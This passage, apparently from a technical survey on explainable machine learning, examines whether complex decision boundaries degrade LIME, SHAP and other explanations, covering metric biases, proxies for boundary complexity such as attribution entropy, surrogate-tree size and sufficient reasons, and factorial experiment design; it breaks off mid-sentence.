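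Repeated runs can also correct a sensitivity score. Let $\bar\phi(x)$ be the average explanation over many runs and $V(x)$ the total variance between runs. For independent runs at two inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi(x)-\hat\phi(x')\|^2 = \|\bar\phi(x)-\bar\phi(x')\|^2 + V(x)+V(x').$$

With 100 features, 200 samples and $k=20$, the explanations from two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.92, while moving the input by half a wave changes the average explanation by 0.54, so without the correction, most of the measured sensitivity would be noise.

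#### Removal creates unfamiliar inputs

Features that are always equal cause problems for removal-based metrics as well as for SHAP. If features 2 and 3 are always equal in the training data, the function $5x_1+x_2+6x_2^2$ matches the original example on all the real data. But removing feature 3 produces the unfamiliar input $(1,1,0)$, which lowers the original example's output by 6 and leaves this function's output unchanged, so their faithfulness scores can differ. Flexible models are less constrained away from the data, where they can behave oddly, so their scores could fall the most even if their explanations were equally good for real inputs.

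In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how far each altered image was from the nearest normal one in an image classifier's internal representation. The insertion metric ranked attribution methods in a fairly stable order across 11 baselines, but 80% of its score came from images far from the normal range. For the deletion metric, 80% of the score came from more ordinary images, but its ranking of more than 15 methods changed heavily with the baseline. None of the existing baselines both removed information well and kept the images realistic.

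The same distance check works on tabular data. If altered inputs lie much further from the training examples for one dataset than for another, the two datasets' deletion scores aren't comparable. An experimenter can also repeat the analysis with several baselines, and a result that holds with only one of them is fragile.

#### A metric can share a definition with a method

Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanations each have the lowest possible infidelity under a particular type of perturbation. The gradient is best for very small changes to single features, ablation for removing one feature at a time, and SHAP for sets of features weighted by the Shapley formula. Amparore and colleagues note that local fidelity similarly favours LIME, because LIME is designed to fit the sampled neighbourhood that the measure tests.

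This effect can be mistaken for an effect of the boundary. If we replace the 6 in front of the product in the three-feature example with a number $c$, the boundary is flat when $c=0$, and the interaction gets stronger as $c$ grows. Ablation's infidelity for single removals is 0 for every $c$, and SHAP's is $c^2/6$. SHAP calculates its own quantity exactly for every $c$, but as $c$ grows, that quantity moves further from the one that scores best on this metric. An experimenter who used only this metric would wrongly conclude that SHAP gets worse as the interaction grows.

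An experimenter should score each explanation method with several perturbations, including the one that matches the method. If the scores still worsen under the matching perturbation as the decision boundary gets more complicated, a mismatch between the method and the metric can't be the whole cause. When there are few enough features to compute exact SHAP values, the experimenter should also compare the estimated values with the exact ones.

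A flat boundary doesn't remove this bias completely. For the linear score $2x_1+x_2$ at $(1,4)$, setting feature 1 to zero lowers the score by 2 and setting feature 2 to zero lowers it by 4, so feature 2 ranks first. But adding equal-sized noise to each feature changes the score twice as much for feature 1, so feature 1 ranks first. Picard and colleagues prove that for linear models, methods such as gradient times input are optimal for deletion with a zero baseline, while the plain gradient is optimal with a noise baseline.

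### Are explanations harder to understand near the boundary?

An explanation can score well on all these measures and still confuse its reader. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023), the study closest to this debate, tested understanding directly. It randomly assigned people with technical backgrounds and experience in data science or machine learning to use LIME or SHAP. After one exclusion, 24 people used LIME and 22 used SHAP. Most had no experience with explanation methods.

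The model was a small neural network that classified homes in the Boston Housing dataset as low, medium or high in price. Jalali and colleagues replaced the names of the five features with codes, because people in a trial had relied on what they already knew about things like crime rates. Participants studied three examples of low-price homes with explanations. For each of two new homes, C1 and C2, they then answered four questions about how features influenced the model. The model had correctly classified both as low-price, but it was less confident about C2, which Jalali and colleagues took to mean that C2 was nearer the boundary. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1.

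| Method | Mean score for C1 (farther) | Mean score for C2 (nearer) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 8.18 | 5.55 | significant |
| LIME | 5.42 | 6.00 | not significant (p = 0.42) |

The fall for SHAP is large, but it was measured on only one home in each condition. C1 and C2 also differed in their feature values and in how their plots looked, and either difference could have made C2 harder. Participants complained that SHAP's plots changed scale, so long bars could represent tiny contributions. Practice is less likely to have caused the fall, because everyone answered C1 first and should have improved by C2. Of the 20 people asked which home was harder, 15 chose C1, and none of those 15 had answered the C2 questions correctly.

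Another part of the study suggests the opposite. Participants tried to predict the model's output for two homes, first with explanations of correctly classified homes and later with explanations of misclassified and counterfactual examples near the boundary. The number who succeeded rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP. Some of the improvement may be practice, because the two homes were the same both times. Even so, explanations from near the boundary can apparently help people learn where the model's output changes.

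C1 and C2 belong to the same model and share one boundary, so neither result is about boundary complexity. The measure of nearness was also a gap between class probabilities, which depends on both distance and how steep the model's output is.

### Declining to explain

If some explanations are poor, a system could withhold them. Amparore and colleagues designed their measures partly for this, so that a user can reject an explanation that falls short of the expected quality. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, make the decision automatic. Their system estimates the quality $q(x)$ of each explanation and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

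$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{decline} & \text{if } q(x)<\tau,\\ \text{prediction and explanation} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the system declines to explain a case, it also withholds the prediction and passes the case to a person. A classifier called REX estimates the quality of an explanation from its attributions and their measured faithfulness and stability. REX learns from examples labelled as good or poor. To count as good in the main tests, an explanation had to be outside both the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10%, and agree with simulated expert judgements about which features were relevant.

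On five datasets, REX ranked a random good explanation above a random poor one between 67% and 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat every alternative on all five. Part of this success comes from giving the classifier two of the measures that determined which explanations were labelled good or poor. Stradiotti and colleagues also collected human ratings of 1,050 explanations, which allow a test that depends less on those measures.

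One alternative, declining when the model was unsure of its prediction, did badly. It would work if explanations failed near the boundary, but on a dataset about sleep it ranked the better explanation first only 24% of the time, so the more confident predictions tended to have the worse explanations. The models in these tests were linear, so their boundaries were flat and lower confidence meant a shorter distance to the boundary. Nearness to the boundary was therefore a poor guide to explanation quality even when the boundary was simple, at least by these labels.

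A system that uses these measures to decide when to withhold an explanation is subject to their faults. For example, if it relies on sensitivity, it will reject exactly correct gradients wherever the model curves. The system should first run the explanation method several times, because more samples can fix an explanation that is only noisy. If the explanation is repeatable but inaccurate over the intended neighbourhood, the system could try offering it for a smaller neighbourhood before withholding it altogether.

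Rejection also complicates comparisons between models. Labelling the worst 10% of each model's explanations as poor guarantees that every model has some poor explanations, even if its boundary is simple. A study of boundary complexity would need to use the same absolute threshold for all models and report how many of each model's explanations were rejected. Otherwise, a model with a complicated boundary could match a model with a simple one on the average quality of accepted explanations just because its hard cases were rejected.

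## Using the complexity of explanations to estimate the complexity of the boundary

Measuring a boundary directly takes a lot of computation when there are many features. Explanations take much less, and researchers studying explanation quality compute them anyway. They could therefore measure the complexity of the explanations instead, but this assumes that a model with complicated explanations has a complicated boundary.

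Estimating a boundary's complexity from explanations is risky when studying whether complicated boundaries make explanations worse. If the complexity measure and the quality score both come from the same explanations, a fault in those explanations can change both and make them correlate, even if the boundary stays the same. A proxy for boundary complexity therefore needs testing on boundaries whose shape the experimenter already knows.

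### Entropy of attributions

Bhatt and colleagues define the complexity of an attribution as its entropy. If $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, its share of the total is $p_i = |\phi_i|/\sum_j|\phi_j|$, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, $\ln d$, when all $d$ features have equal shares. Bhatt and colleagues proposed it to measure how hard an explanation is to read, because people can't process a lot of information at once. Using it to measure the complexity of the boundary goes beyond that purpose and can give the wrong answer, since a complicated boundary can produce explanations with low entropy and a simple one can produce explanations with high entropy.

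A linear model that adds up 20 features has a flat boundary, but the entropy of its SHAP values depends on the input. If each feature is one unit above its average, every SHAP value is 1 and the entropy is $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, the highest possible for 20 features. If only one feature differs from its average, the entropy is 0.

Suppose a classifier divides a square into a checkerboard, with an even number of cells in each row and column and the classes coded as 1 and −1. Each row and column has as many cells of one class as of the other, so the average class is still 0 when one coordinate is known. SHAP therefore splits the prediction equally between the two features, and the entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ at every input. This is the highest entropy a two-feature explanation can have, and it is the same for a board with 4 cells as for one with 10,000.

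Raw entropies are also hard to compare across datasets because the maximum rises with the number of features. The datasets in the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues have between 4 and 1,776 features, so the maximum ranges from 1.39 to 7.48 even before data preparation replaces each categorical feature with several on-off features. They report a correlation of 0.71 between entropy and the number of features.

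Dividing by $\ln d$ puts every dataset on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't make entropy a measure of the boundary.

| Classifier | Entropy | Entropy divided by ln d |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 20 features, equal contributions | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Checkerboard, 2 features | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Checkerboard, 2 features plus 18 that the model ignores | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The flat boundary still gets the maximum score, and the checkerboard's score still doesn't depend on the number of cells. Normalising also adds a new problem, because the checkerboard's score falls from 1.00 to 0.23 when the dataset gains features that the model doesn't use.

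An explanation's entropy can also change while the model stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two explanations, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, of the same prediction. Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, $(-0.5,0.5)$, has the maximum entropy for two features. They also describe procedures for combining explanations into one with lower entropy without changing the model.

Estimator noise has a larger effect. Suppose the wavy score with $k=20$ has 98 extra features that the model ignores, and the simple version of LIME from the earlier noise calculation explains the input $(0,0.5)$. The exact coefficients are −0.27, 1 and 98 zeros, with an entropy of 0.52. With 200 samples, noise gives each unused feature a small coefficient, and together these make up about 80% of the total absolute size of the coefficients. The entropy rises to about 4.0, and with 2,000 samples it is still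 about 3.0. The noisier explanations are also less faithful, so an experimenter who changed only the number of samples would find that higher entropy goes with worse explanations. If they treated entropy as a measure of boundary complexity, they would take this as evidence for the common view, even though the boundary was the same throughout.

### Size of a surrogate tree

A decision tree that imitates the whole model is a more promising proxy, because it has to reproduce the predicted classes. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, proposed training neural networks so that a small tree can imitate them, and they also use the size of the tree to measure the complexity of a network's boundary. Their method, tree regularisation, works as follows:

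1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and record the classes it predicts.
2. Fit a decision tree to these predictions, and prune branches that don't improve it.
3. Count the yes-or-no decisions that each input passes through in the tree. The average is the average path length, $\Omega(W)$, where $W$ stands for the network's weights.
4. Train a second, small network to predict the path length from the weights. This step is necessary because neural networks learn by following gradients, and a fitted tree has no useful gradient. The second network learns from weights that the main network had at earlier stages of training, and from random weights, each paired with its true path length.
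5. Train the main network to minimise its prediction error plus a penalty on the estimated path length $\hat\Omega$:

$$\min_W\ \sum_n \mathrm{loss}\bigl(y_n,\hat y_n(W)\bigr) + \lambda\,\hat\Omega(W).$$

A larger $\lambda$ pushes the network towards predictions that a shorter tree can reproduce. Wu and colleagues chose path length over the total number of nodes because a person working through one prediction follows only one path.

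They first tested the penalty on 500 points separated by a parabola, after flipping 10% of the labels in a region near the curve. They compared it with L1 and L2 penalties, which penalise large weights. Strong L1 and L2 penalties produced straight boundaries with poor accuracy. The tree penalty produced boundaries made of horizontal and vertical steps, which predicted better at path lengths below 5. On artificial sequences, they measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Tree-regularised networks reached an AUC of nearly 0.9 with a path length of 10, whereas networks trained with the other penalties needed a path length of more than 25.

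The next table shows the results on medical records and speech recordings. The gains are relative to networks trained with other penalties that have similar path lengths. Agreement is the share of test examples on which the tree and the tree-regularised network predict the same class.

| Task | Path length | Gain in AUC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of patients with sepsis | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 | 81–93% |
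| Low CD4 blood-cell count in HIV patients | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
| Poor adherence to HIV treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 90% |
| Recognising consonants such as "b" and "g" | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 | 85% |

A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. He also noticed that the mortality tree predicted a high risk of death for some young patients without organ failure, which led to hypotheses about missing variables.

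These results are good for the original purpose of making networks that people can simulate by hand, but they are weaker evidence that path length measures the boundary's complexity. The penalty reduced path length, which the comparison also used to measure complexity, and only the two-dimensional task allowed a check against the boundary itself.

#### Separate trees for separate regions

One tree may be too crude for a whole model. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) fits a separate tree in each of several regions, which experts can choose in advance. Doctors might treat surgical and non-surgical patients as separate regions. Penalising the sum of the path lengths made some regions trivially simple while others stayed complicated. Penalising only the region with the longest average path fixed this, but training took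 about nine times as long because two regions could alternately become more complicated. The final version penalises a few of the most complicated regions at once.

They tested it on an artificial problem whose true boundary jumps up or down between five regions. The networks learned from 250 examples with noisy labels, and the test set had 5,000 examples.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Path length, averaged over regions |
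|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| L2 | 85.5% | 16.1 |
| One tree for the whole model | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Regional trees, sum of path lengths | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Regional trees, worst regions only | 93.1% | 8.2 |

The unpenalised network overfitted the noise, and its long paths are consistent with a ragged boundary. But the network with the shortest paths was much less accurate than both regional versions, so a short path doesn't mean a network has learned the true boundary. The measurement also depends on how many trees the experimenter allows. A tree for the whole model overstates the path length needed within one region, so Wu and colleagues recalculated every network's path length region by region before comparing them.

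#### A flat boundary that needs a large tree

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so its boundary consists of steps parallel to the axes. It can reproduce a horizontal line with one split, but it can only approximate a diagonal.

Suppose inputs are uniform over a square and the boundary is the diagonal $x_2=x_1$. A decision tree can split the square into quarters using two decisions per input. Two of the quarters each contain only one class, and the diagonal runs through the other two, which the tree splits again in the same way. After six rounds of splitting, the tree has 190 leaves and agrees with the classifier on 99.2% of inputs.

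| Boundary | Leaves | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line | 2 | 1 |
| Diagonal line, 99.2% agreement | 190 | 3.9 |
| Checkerboard with 4 cells | 4 | 2 |
| Checkerboard with 16 cells | 16 | 4 |

The diagonal line is about as complicated as a 16-cell checkerboard when measured by path length, and far more complicated when measured by number of leaves. Each extra round roughly doubles the number of leaves, but the path length never exceeds 4 because half of the remaining inputs reach a leaf in every round. Rotating the data by 45 degrees would reduce the tree to a single split without changing the shape of the boundary, so both measures depend on how well the boundary lines up with the features.

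In the parabola experiment on tree regularisation, the strong L2 penalty produced a flat boundary and the tree penalty produced a stepped one. If complexity means departure from flatness, the L2 boundary was simpler, regardless of the path lengths.

#### Choices made when fitting the tree

The size of the tree also depends on how closely it has to match the model. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) set a minimum number of training examples per leaf, and a higher minimum gives a smaller tree. They used 1,000 for the medical and speech tasks. With 10,000 examples from the wavy classifier, that setting would allow at most ten leaves, too few to follow twenty waves. A single split at $x_2=0$ agrees with the classifier on 96.8% of inputs for both $k=1$ and $k=20$, which is closer agreement than on any of the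 medical or speech tasks above. But the path length is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the two boundaries.

Fitting a tree to the same network more than once can also produce different path lengths. The paper on regional trees attributes this to the standard software, which examined a random selection of features at each split. Fixing the random seed cut the mean squared error of the estimated path length from 0.116 to 0.024. Without pruning, a tree can contain extra branches that lengthen its paths without changing its predictions.

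Even within a fixed collection of trees, the one with the best trade-off between complexity and error can depend on how complexity is measured. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) compares three measures. The best tree had a depth of 8 when the measure was depth, 6 when it was the length of the compressed tree file, and 11 when it was the entropy of how the examples were spread over the leaves. A study that uses tree size as a proxy should therefore fix the measure, the minimum leaf size and the required agreement before comparing models.

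### Size of the smallest sufficient reason

The third proxy is based on a theorem. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient reason is like an anchor with precision 1, except that it fixes exact values. If every input has a short sufficient reason, we might expect the classifier to be simple.

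For classifiers of on-off features, computer scientists call the size of the smallest sufficient reason certificate complexity. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) gives the formal definition. For a classifier $f$ and an input $x$,

$$C(f,x)=\min\bigl\{|S| : f(z)=f(x)\ \text{for every } z \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S\bigr\}.$$

Let $C_1(f)$ be the largest value of $C(f,x)$ among inputs in class 1, and $C_0(f)$ the largest among inputs in class 0. Let $D(f)$ be the depth of the shallowest decision tree that reproduces $f$ exactly. The theorem is

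$$D(f)\le C_0(f)\,C_1(f).$$

*Complexity Measures on the Symmetric Group and Beyond* (2020) proves a bound of this kind with an algorithm that reads the features of an unknown input a few at a time:

1. Choose a reason for class 1 that is compatible with the values read so far, and read all its features. This takes at most $C_1$ readings.
2. If the values read so far settle the class, stop. Otherwise, repeat step 1 with another compatible reason.

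The algorithm needs at most $C_0$ rounds. A reason for class 1 and a reason for class 0 must require different values for at least one feature, because otherwise some input could satisfy both and belong to both classes. In each round, the algorithm therefore reads at least one new feature from every reason for class 0 that is still possible. After $C_0$ rounds, either it has read a whole reason for class 0, or no such reason is possible and the class must be 1.

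For example, let $f$ be 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if features 3 and 4 are both on. Two features are always enough to guarantee either class, so the bound is $2\times2=4$. For the input $(1,0,1,0)$, the first round reads features 1 and 2 and finds feature 2 off. The second reads features 3 and 4 and finds feature 4 off, so the class is 0. Every tree for this function needs four readings in the worst case, so the bound is exact.

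The features tested on any path through an exact tree form a sufficient reason, so $D(f)$ is also at least as large as both $C_0(f)$ and $C_1(f)$. Together with the previous bound, this means that a classifier has a shallow exact tree exactly when the reasons for both classes are small. This connects the complexity of explanations to that of the classifier, but tree depth does not measure how flat the boundary is, as the diagonal line showed.

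#### Majority voting

Suppose a classifier has an odd number $n$ of on-off features and chooses class 1 when more than half are on. Its boundary is the flat surface $x_1+\dots+x_n=n/2$. To guarantee the result, a reason has to fix $(n+1)/2$ features on the winning side, because with fewer, the remaining features could change the result. With 21 features, every smallest reason has 11 features, even though the boundary is flat.

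The table compares majority voting with other classifiers of 21 features, assuming all combinations of values are equally likely. The SHAP values are for the input with every feature on.

| Class 1 when | Boundary | Smallest reason, worst input | Average path length of an exact tree | SHAP entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is on | flat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All 21 features are on | flat | 21 | 2.0 | 3.04 |
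| More than half are on | flat | 11 | 18.3 | 3.04 |
| Exactly one of features 1 and 2 is on | not flat | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| An odd number are on | not flat | 21 | 21 | 3.04 |

Flat boundaries cover the whole range of reason sizes, from 1 to 21. All three proxies also rank majority voting far above the classifier in the fourth row, which no flat boundary can reproduce. The proxies agree because each rises when a prediction depends on many features.

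Choosing a related measure wouldn't help. *Boolean Function Complexity Measures* (Cai and Langley, 2020) describes six measures of on-off functions, including tree depth, certificate complexity and sensitivity, which counts the single-feature changes that alter the class. Each of the six is at most a constant times a fixed power of any other. A tree for majority voting may have to test all $n$ features, so all six measures must grow with $n$ for this function.

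#### Averages and computing costs

The theorem is about the worst input, but an experimenter would more naturally average the size of explanations over a dataset. *Submodular Goal Value of Boolean Functions* (2017) notes that worst-case tree depth is at most quadratic in worst-case certificate size, but cites a function whose average tree depth is exponentially larger than its average certificate size. A low average reason size therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier has a tree with short average paths.

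Smallest reasons also take a lot of computation to find, which removes the main motive for using a proxy. Bassan and colleagues cite proofs that finding them is NP-hard for decision trees, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and that it is even harder for neural networks.

A faster method is to start with all the features and drop them one by one as long as the guarantee holds. This gives a reason that can't be shortened, but not necessarily the smallest one. Suppose a classifier chooses class 1 if feature 1 is on or if features 2 to 21 are all on, and the input has every feature on. The smallest reason is feature 1 alone, but if the method drops feature 1 first, it ends with the other 20 features. The reason's size for the same prediction can be 1 or 20, depending on the order in which features are dropped. This boundary is flat too, because the rule is equivalent to checking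 whether $20x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{21}$ is at least 20.

### How to validate a proxy

An experimenter can test any of these proxies before relying on it:

1. Vary a known boundary. Write a family of classifiers that differ in one property, such as the number of waves, and check that the proxy rises with it. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), a study of how well validation results predict accuracy, offers a useful model. It uses a ladder of five problems, always with two features, and repeats each setting 60 times. However, its upper three levels increase both the non-linearity and the overlap between the classes. A proxy that rose along this ladder might be responding only to the overlap, so it is better to vary the two separately.
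2. Hold the number of features fixed, along with the number of samples and the inputs' distances from the boundary. Otherwise, the proxy can rise for reasons unrelated to the boundary's shape.
3. Include flat boundaries as controls. Rotate a flat boundary, and spread a linear score over more of the available features. The boundary stays flat, so a valid proxy should barely change.
4. Measure the noise. Run the explanation method several times on the same model and compare this variation with the change between models. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) shows why this matters. It measures how explanations change when a numerical feature is sorted into bins. With five or more bins, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between repeated runs. The paper also warns that with 120 paired inputs, even small differences can be statistically significant, so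 the size of the change needs reporting as well.
5. Use two unrelated forms of explanation. Attribution entropy and the size of sufficient reasons are a poor pair because both depend on how many features matter. A better partner for entropy is a surrogate tree that can split on weighted sums of features, because it reproduces any flat boundary with one split.
6. Check the proxy against a direct boundary measure on a few trained models, since real boundaries may differ from hand-written ones.

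The wavy classifier is a simple version of the first test, with two features throughout. The entropies and reason sizes are averages over the whole rectangle, and the path length is for the smallest tree with at least 95% agreement.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum slope of the boundary | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Entropy of gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
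| Entropy of SHAP values | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Path length of the surrogate tree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size of the smallest sufficient reason | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

None of the proxies passes. The entropy of the gradients rises at first, but it falls again once the slope in the $x_1$ direction dominates and the attribution concentrates on that feature. Testing only $k=1$ and $k=20$ would have missed this and made the proxy look valid. The other three don't change with $k$. The average size of sufficient reasons does track a different kind of complexity, the height of the waves. It increases from 1.1 to 1.5 when the height is raised from 0.1 to 0.5, because an input needs both features only if it lies within the band that the waves cover.

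Surrogate trees can pass this test if the required agreement is strict enough. At 99% agreement, even a tree with diagonal splits has to follow most of the waves individually, so its size grows with their number. But the tree can only learn a wave if the training data include examples between the wave and the line $x_2=0$. With 10,000 examples, about eight fall in this region for each half-wave when $k=20$, and fewer than one when $k=200$. Detecting finer waves therefore takes more data. Adding features also spreads the examples more thinly, so a tree accurate enough to serve as a proxy may no longer be easy to build.

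## How to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the model

Datasets usually differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference affected the explanations. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, for example, the number of features, the number of classes and the share of categorical features all vary from one dataset to the next. In a factorial experiment, researchers set such properties deliberately and train every chosen type of model on every dataset. Each combination of data and model is called a cell. If two cells differ in only one setting, any difference in their results beyond chance is due to that setting.

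### Step 1: vary the data alone

The wavy rule is a convenient starting point because its ideal boundary is known. The experimenter draws training examples from the rectangle, labels them with this rule, and then changes one of four settings at a time. In Ho's terms, these settings affect different sources of difficulty.

| Setting | What it makes harder | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wave frequency $k$ | Boundary complexity: the ideal boundary has more and steeper waves | The lowest possible error rate, which is 0 |
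| Label noise | Class ambiguity: with 10% of labels flipped, no classifier can expect an error below 10% on fresh labels | The ideal boundary, if fewer than half the labels are flipped |
| Irrelevant features | Sample sparsity: the same examples spread over more dimensions | The ideal boundary and the lowest possible error rate |
| Sample size (reduced) | Sample sparsity: fewer examples show where the boundary runs | The ideal boundary and the lowest possible error rate |

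Only $k$ changes the boundary that a perfect learner would find. The other three can change the learned boundary only by affecting training, so the same change may have a large effect on one model and none on another.

Even raising $k$ has a side effect, because it leaves fewer training examples for each wave. To keep about eight examples between each half-wave and the line $x_2=0$, the sample would have to grow from 500 for $k=1$ to 10,000 for $k=20$. It is worth comparing values of $k$ both at a fixed sample size and at a fixed number of examples per half-wave.

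"Noise" also has more than one meaning. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes a data generator with separate settings for correlated features, squared terms, interactions and noise. The generator adds the noise to the score before choosing the label, so most wrong labels fall near the boundary. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, an example with a score of 0.5 gets the wrong label 2% of the time, and one with a score of 0.05 gets it 42% of the time. Flipping labels at random spreads the errors evenly, including deep inside each class, where a flexible model may form separate regions around them.

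The settings in such a generator can also affect each other. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve centred on the threshold and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If extra squared terms raise the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 2, the share of wrong labels falls from 15% to 8%. The experimenter should therefore rescale the scores after adding terms, or the more non-linear dataset will also have fewer wrong labels.

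*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) concedes that synthetic and real datasets almost certainly differ. Three of the four settings can help narrow this gap, because an experimenter can also flip labels, add irrelevant columns or discard examples in a real dataset. The experimenter cannot set the fourth, the ideal boundary, in real data.

### Step 2: vary the model alone

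The experimenter can isolate the model's effect by keeping the training data fixed while changing the network's depth, width, regularisation or smoothness. Any label errors should also be identical for every network. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, kept the same wrong labels throughout their noisy experiments, so their narrow and wide networks were trained on the same errors. Repeating the comparison with different random label errors would show whether the result depends on one particular set.

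Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, varied depth in this way. They trained four ResNets and three DenseNets (two families of image-recognition network) from scratch, with a shared training set-up and three random seeds. They also included pretrained networks, one of which had first learned from over a million other images. Comparing that network with one trained from scratch changes the data as well as the model, so that comparison doesn't belong in this step.

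Width and regularisation change capacity in different ways. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) reports that networks of intermediate width generalise best when there is enough label noise relative to the sample size. It also reports that generalisation deteriorates more at large widths when the penalties on the weights are stronger. Grouping narrow networks with heavily regularised ones as "low capacity" would therefore mix two different effects.

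Mehrpanah treats network architecture as a root cause of rapidly varying gradients. Replacing ReLU units with smoother ones could make the score's gradients vary less rapidly while barely moving the decision boundary, which would help show whether the gradients or the boundary affects explanations.

Every cell needs several networks trained with different random seeds, because with only one, random variation in training could be mistaken for an effect of width. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (Sarwate, 2023) lists the starting weights, the order of the training batches, data sampling and parallel computation among the main sources of randomness. It also illustrates how two models can have the same test accuracy but different boundaries.

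A full factorial design with three levels for each of the four data settings and four model settings has $3^8=6{,}561$ cells, or 32,805 networks at five seeds each. A smaller design changes one data setting at a time from a baseline, which gives nine datasets, and varies the model settings the same way, which gives nine types of model. Crossing them gives 81 cells and 405 networks. This design can detect interactions between data and model, but not between two data settings, such as label noise and sample size.

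### Step 3: measure the learned boundary in every cell

Adding parameters to a model doesn't necessarily change its decision boundary, so counting parameters can't replace measuring the boundary's complexity. In experiments by Somepalli and colleagues, the boundaries learned from clean labels changed little as network width increased beyond 4, although the standard width is 64.

In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) count the separate class regions in a flat slice through three training images. They applied this measure to convolutional networks of different widths, each trained on clean labels and on labels with 10% corrupted. They used three seeds and the same 500 sets of three images for every network. Using the same slices removes one source of chance variation, because a difference between two networks can't come from examining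 different parts of the input space.

The measure also has to suit the setting the experimenter varies. Counting regions works well for islands around mislabelled examples but can miss waves. For example, the wavy classifier has two regions over the whole rectangle for both $k=1$ and $k=20$. A study that varies $k$ needs a measure that responds to bending, such as Guan and Loew's local score.

Where the slices lie matters as well. Somepalli and colleagues found that slices through images with shuffled pixels were almost uniform, even for networks with intricate boundaries between real images. They prove that this must happen for sufficiently smooth networks. Let a network have $n$ inputs between 0 and 1, an output between 0 and 1, and a slope of at most $L/\sqrt n$. For a uniformly random input, the output is within $t$ of its median with probability at least

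$$1-\frac{L\,e^{-2\pi n t^2/L^2}}{\pi t\sqrt n}.$$

When inputs are the size of a small colour photograph (3,072 values) and $L=10$, at least 91% of random inputs get an output within 0.1 of the median. Sampling the boundary around random inputs could therefore make very different networks look equally simple.

### Step 4: explain the same inputs with the same amount of noise

The experimenter should explain every model's predictions on the same test inputs. Pereira and colleagues did this within each dataset, choosing up to five inputs per class once and reusing them for every model and method. They also separated inputs that all the models classified correctly from those that all of them got wrong. This holds correctness constant, but on a hard dataset the inputs that every model gets right may be unusually easy. The experimenter should therefore also record how far each input lies from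 each model's decision boundary.

The comparison should include at least one explanation method that uses the model's score, such as LIME, and at least one that uses only the predicted class, such as anchors. If only the score-based explanations get worse, the cause may be the shape of the score away from the boundary.

The error measure has to mean the same thing for every combination of data and model. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) uses two measures of fidelity. The first compares the explanation's top features with the model's coefficients, so it works for logistic regression but not for a deep network. The second adds noise to the remaining features and records how much the prediction changes. It works for both types of model, so only the second can support a comparison between them. Explanations should also be compared with the trained model,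 not with the rule that generated the data, because an explanation can correctly show that the model ignores a relevant feature.

Estimator noise can differ between models even when the number of samples is the same. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) found a strong correlation between a model's complexity and the average uncertainty of its explanations. In the earlier LIME calculation with 10 features, 200 samples were plenty for $k=1$ but left a typical error of 0.15 for $k=20$. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 1,700 samples, or about 17,000 if there are 100 features. The experimenter should run each explanation repeatedly and add samples until the variation between runs falls below the same limit in every cell.

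A second analysis at a fixed number of samples is useful because users have limited computation. If complicated boundaries are associated with worse explanations at 200 samples but not after the noise has been equalised, the problem is real but more computation can fix it.

### Step 5: analyse the main effects and the interaction

Suppose an experiment produces the following surrogate errors. The numbers are invented, and each is the average over all the seeds in a cell.

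| | Small model | Large model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy data | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Hard data | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.15 | |

The main effect of the data is the difference between the row averages, $0.17-0.05=0.12$. The main effect of capacity is the difference between the column averages, $0.15-0.07=0.08$. The interaction is the amount by which the effect of capacity changes between datasets:

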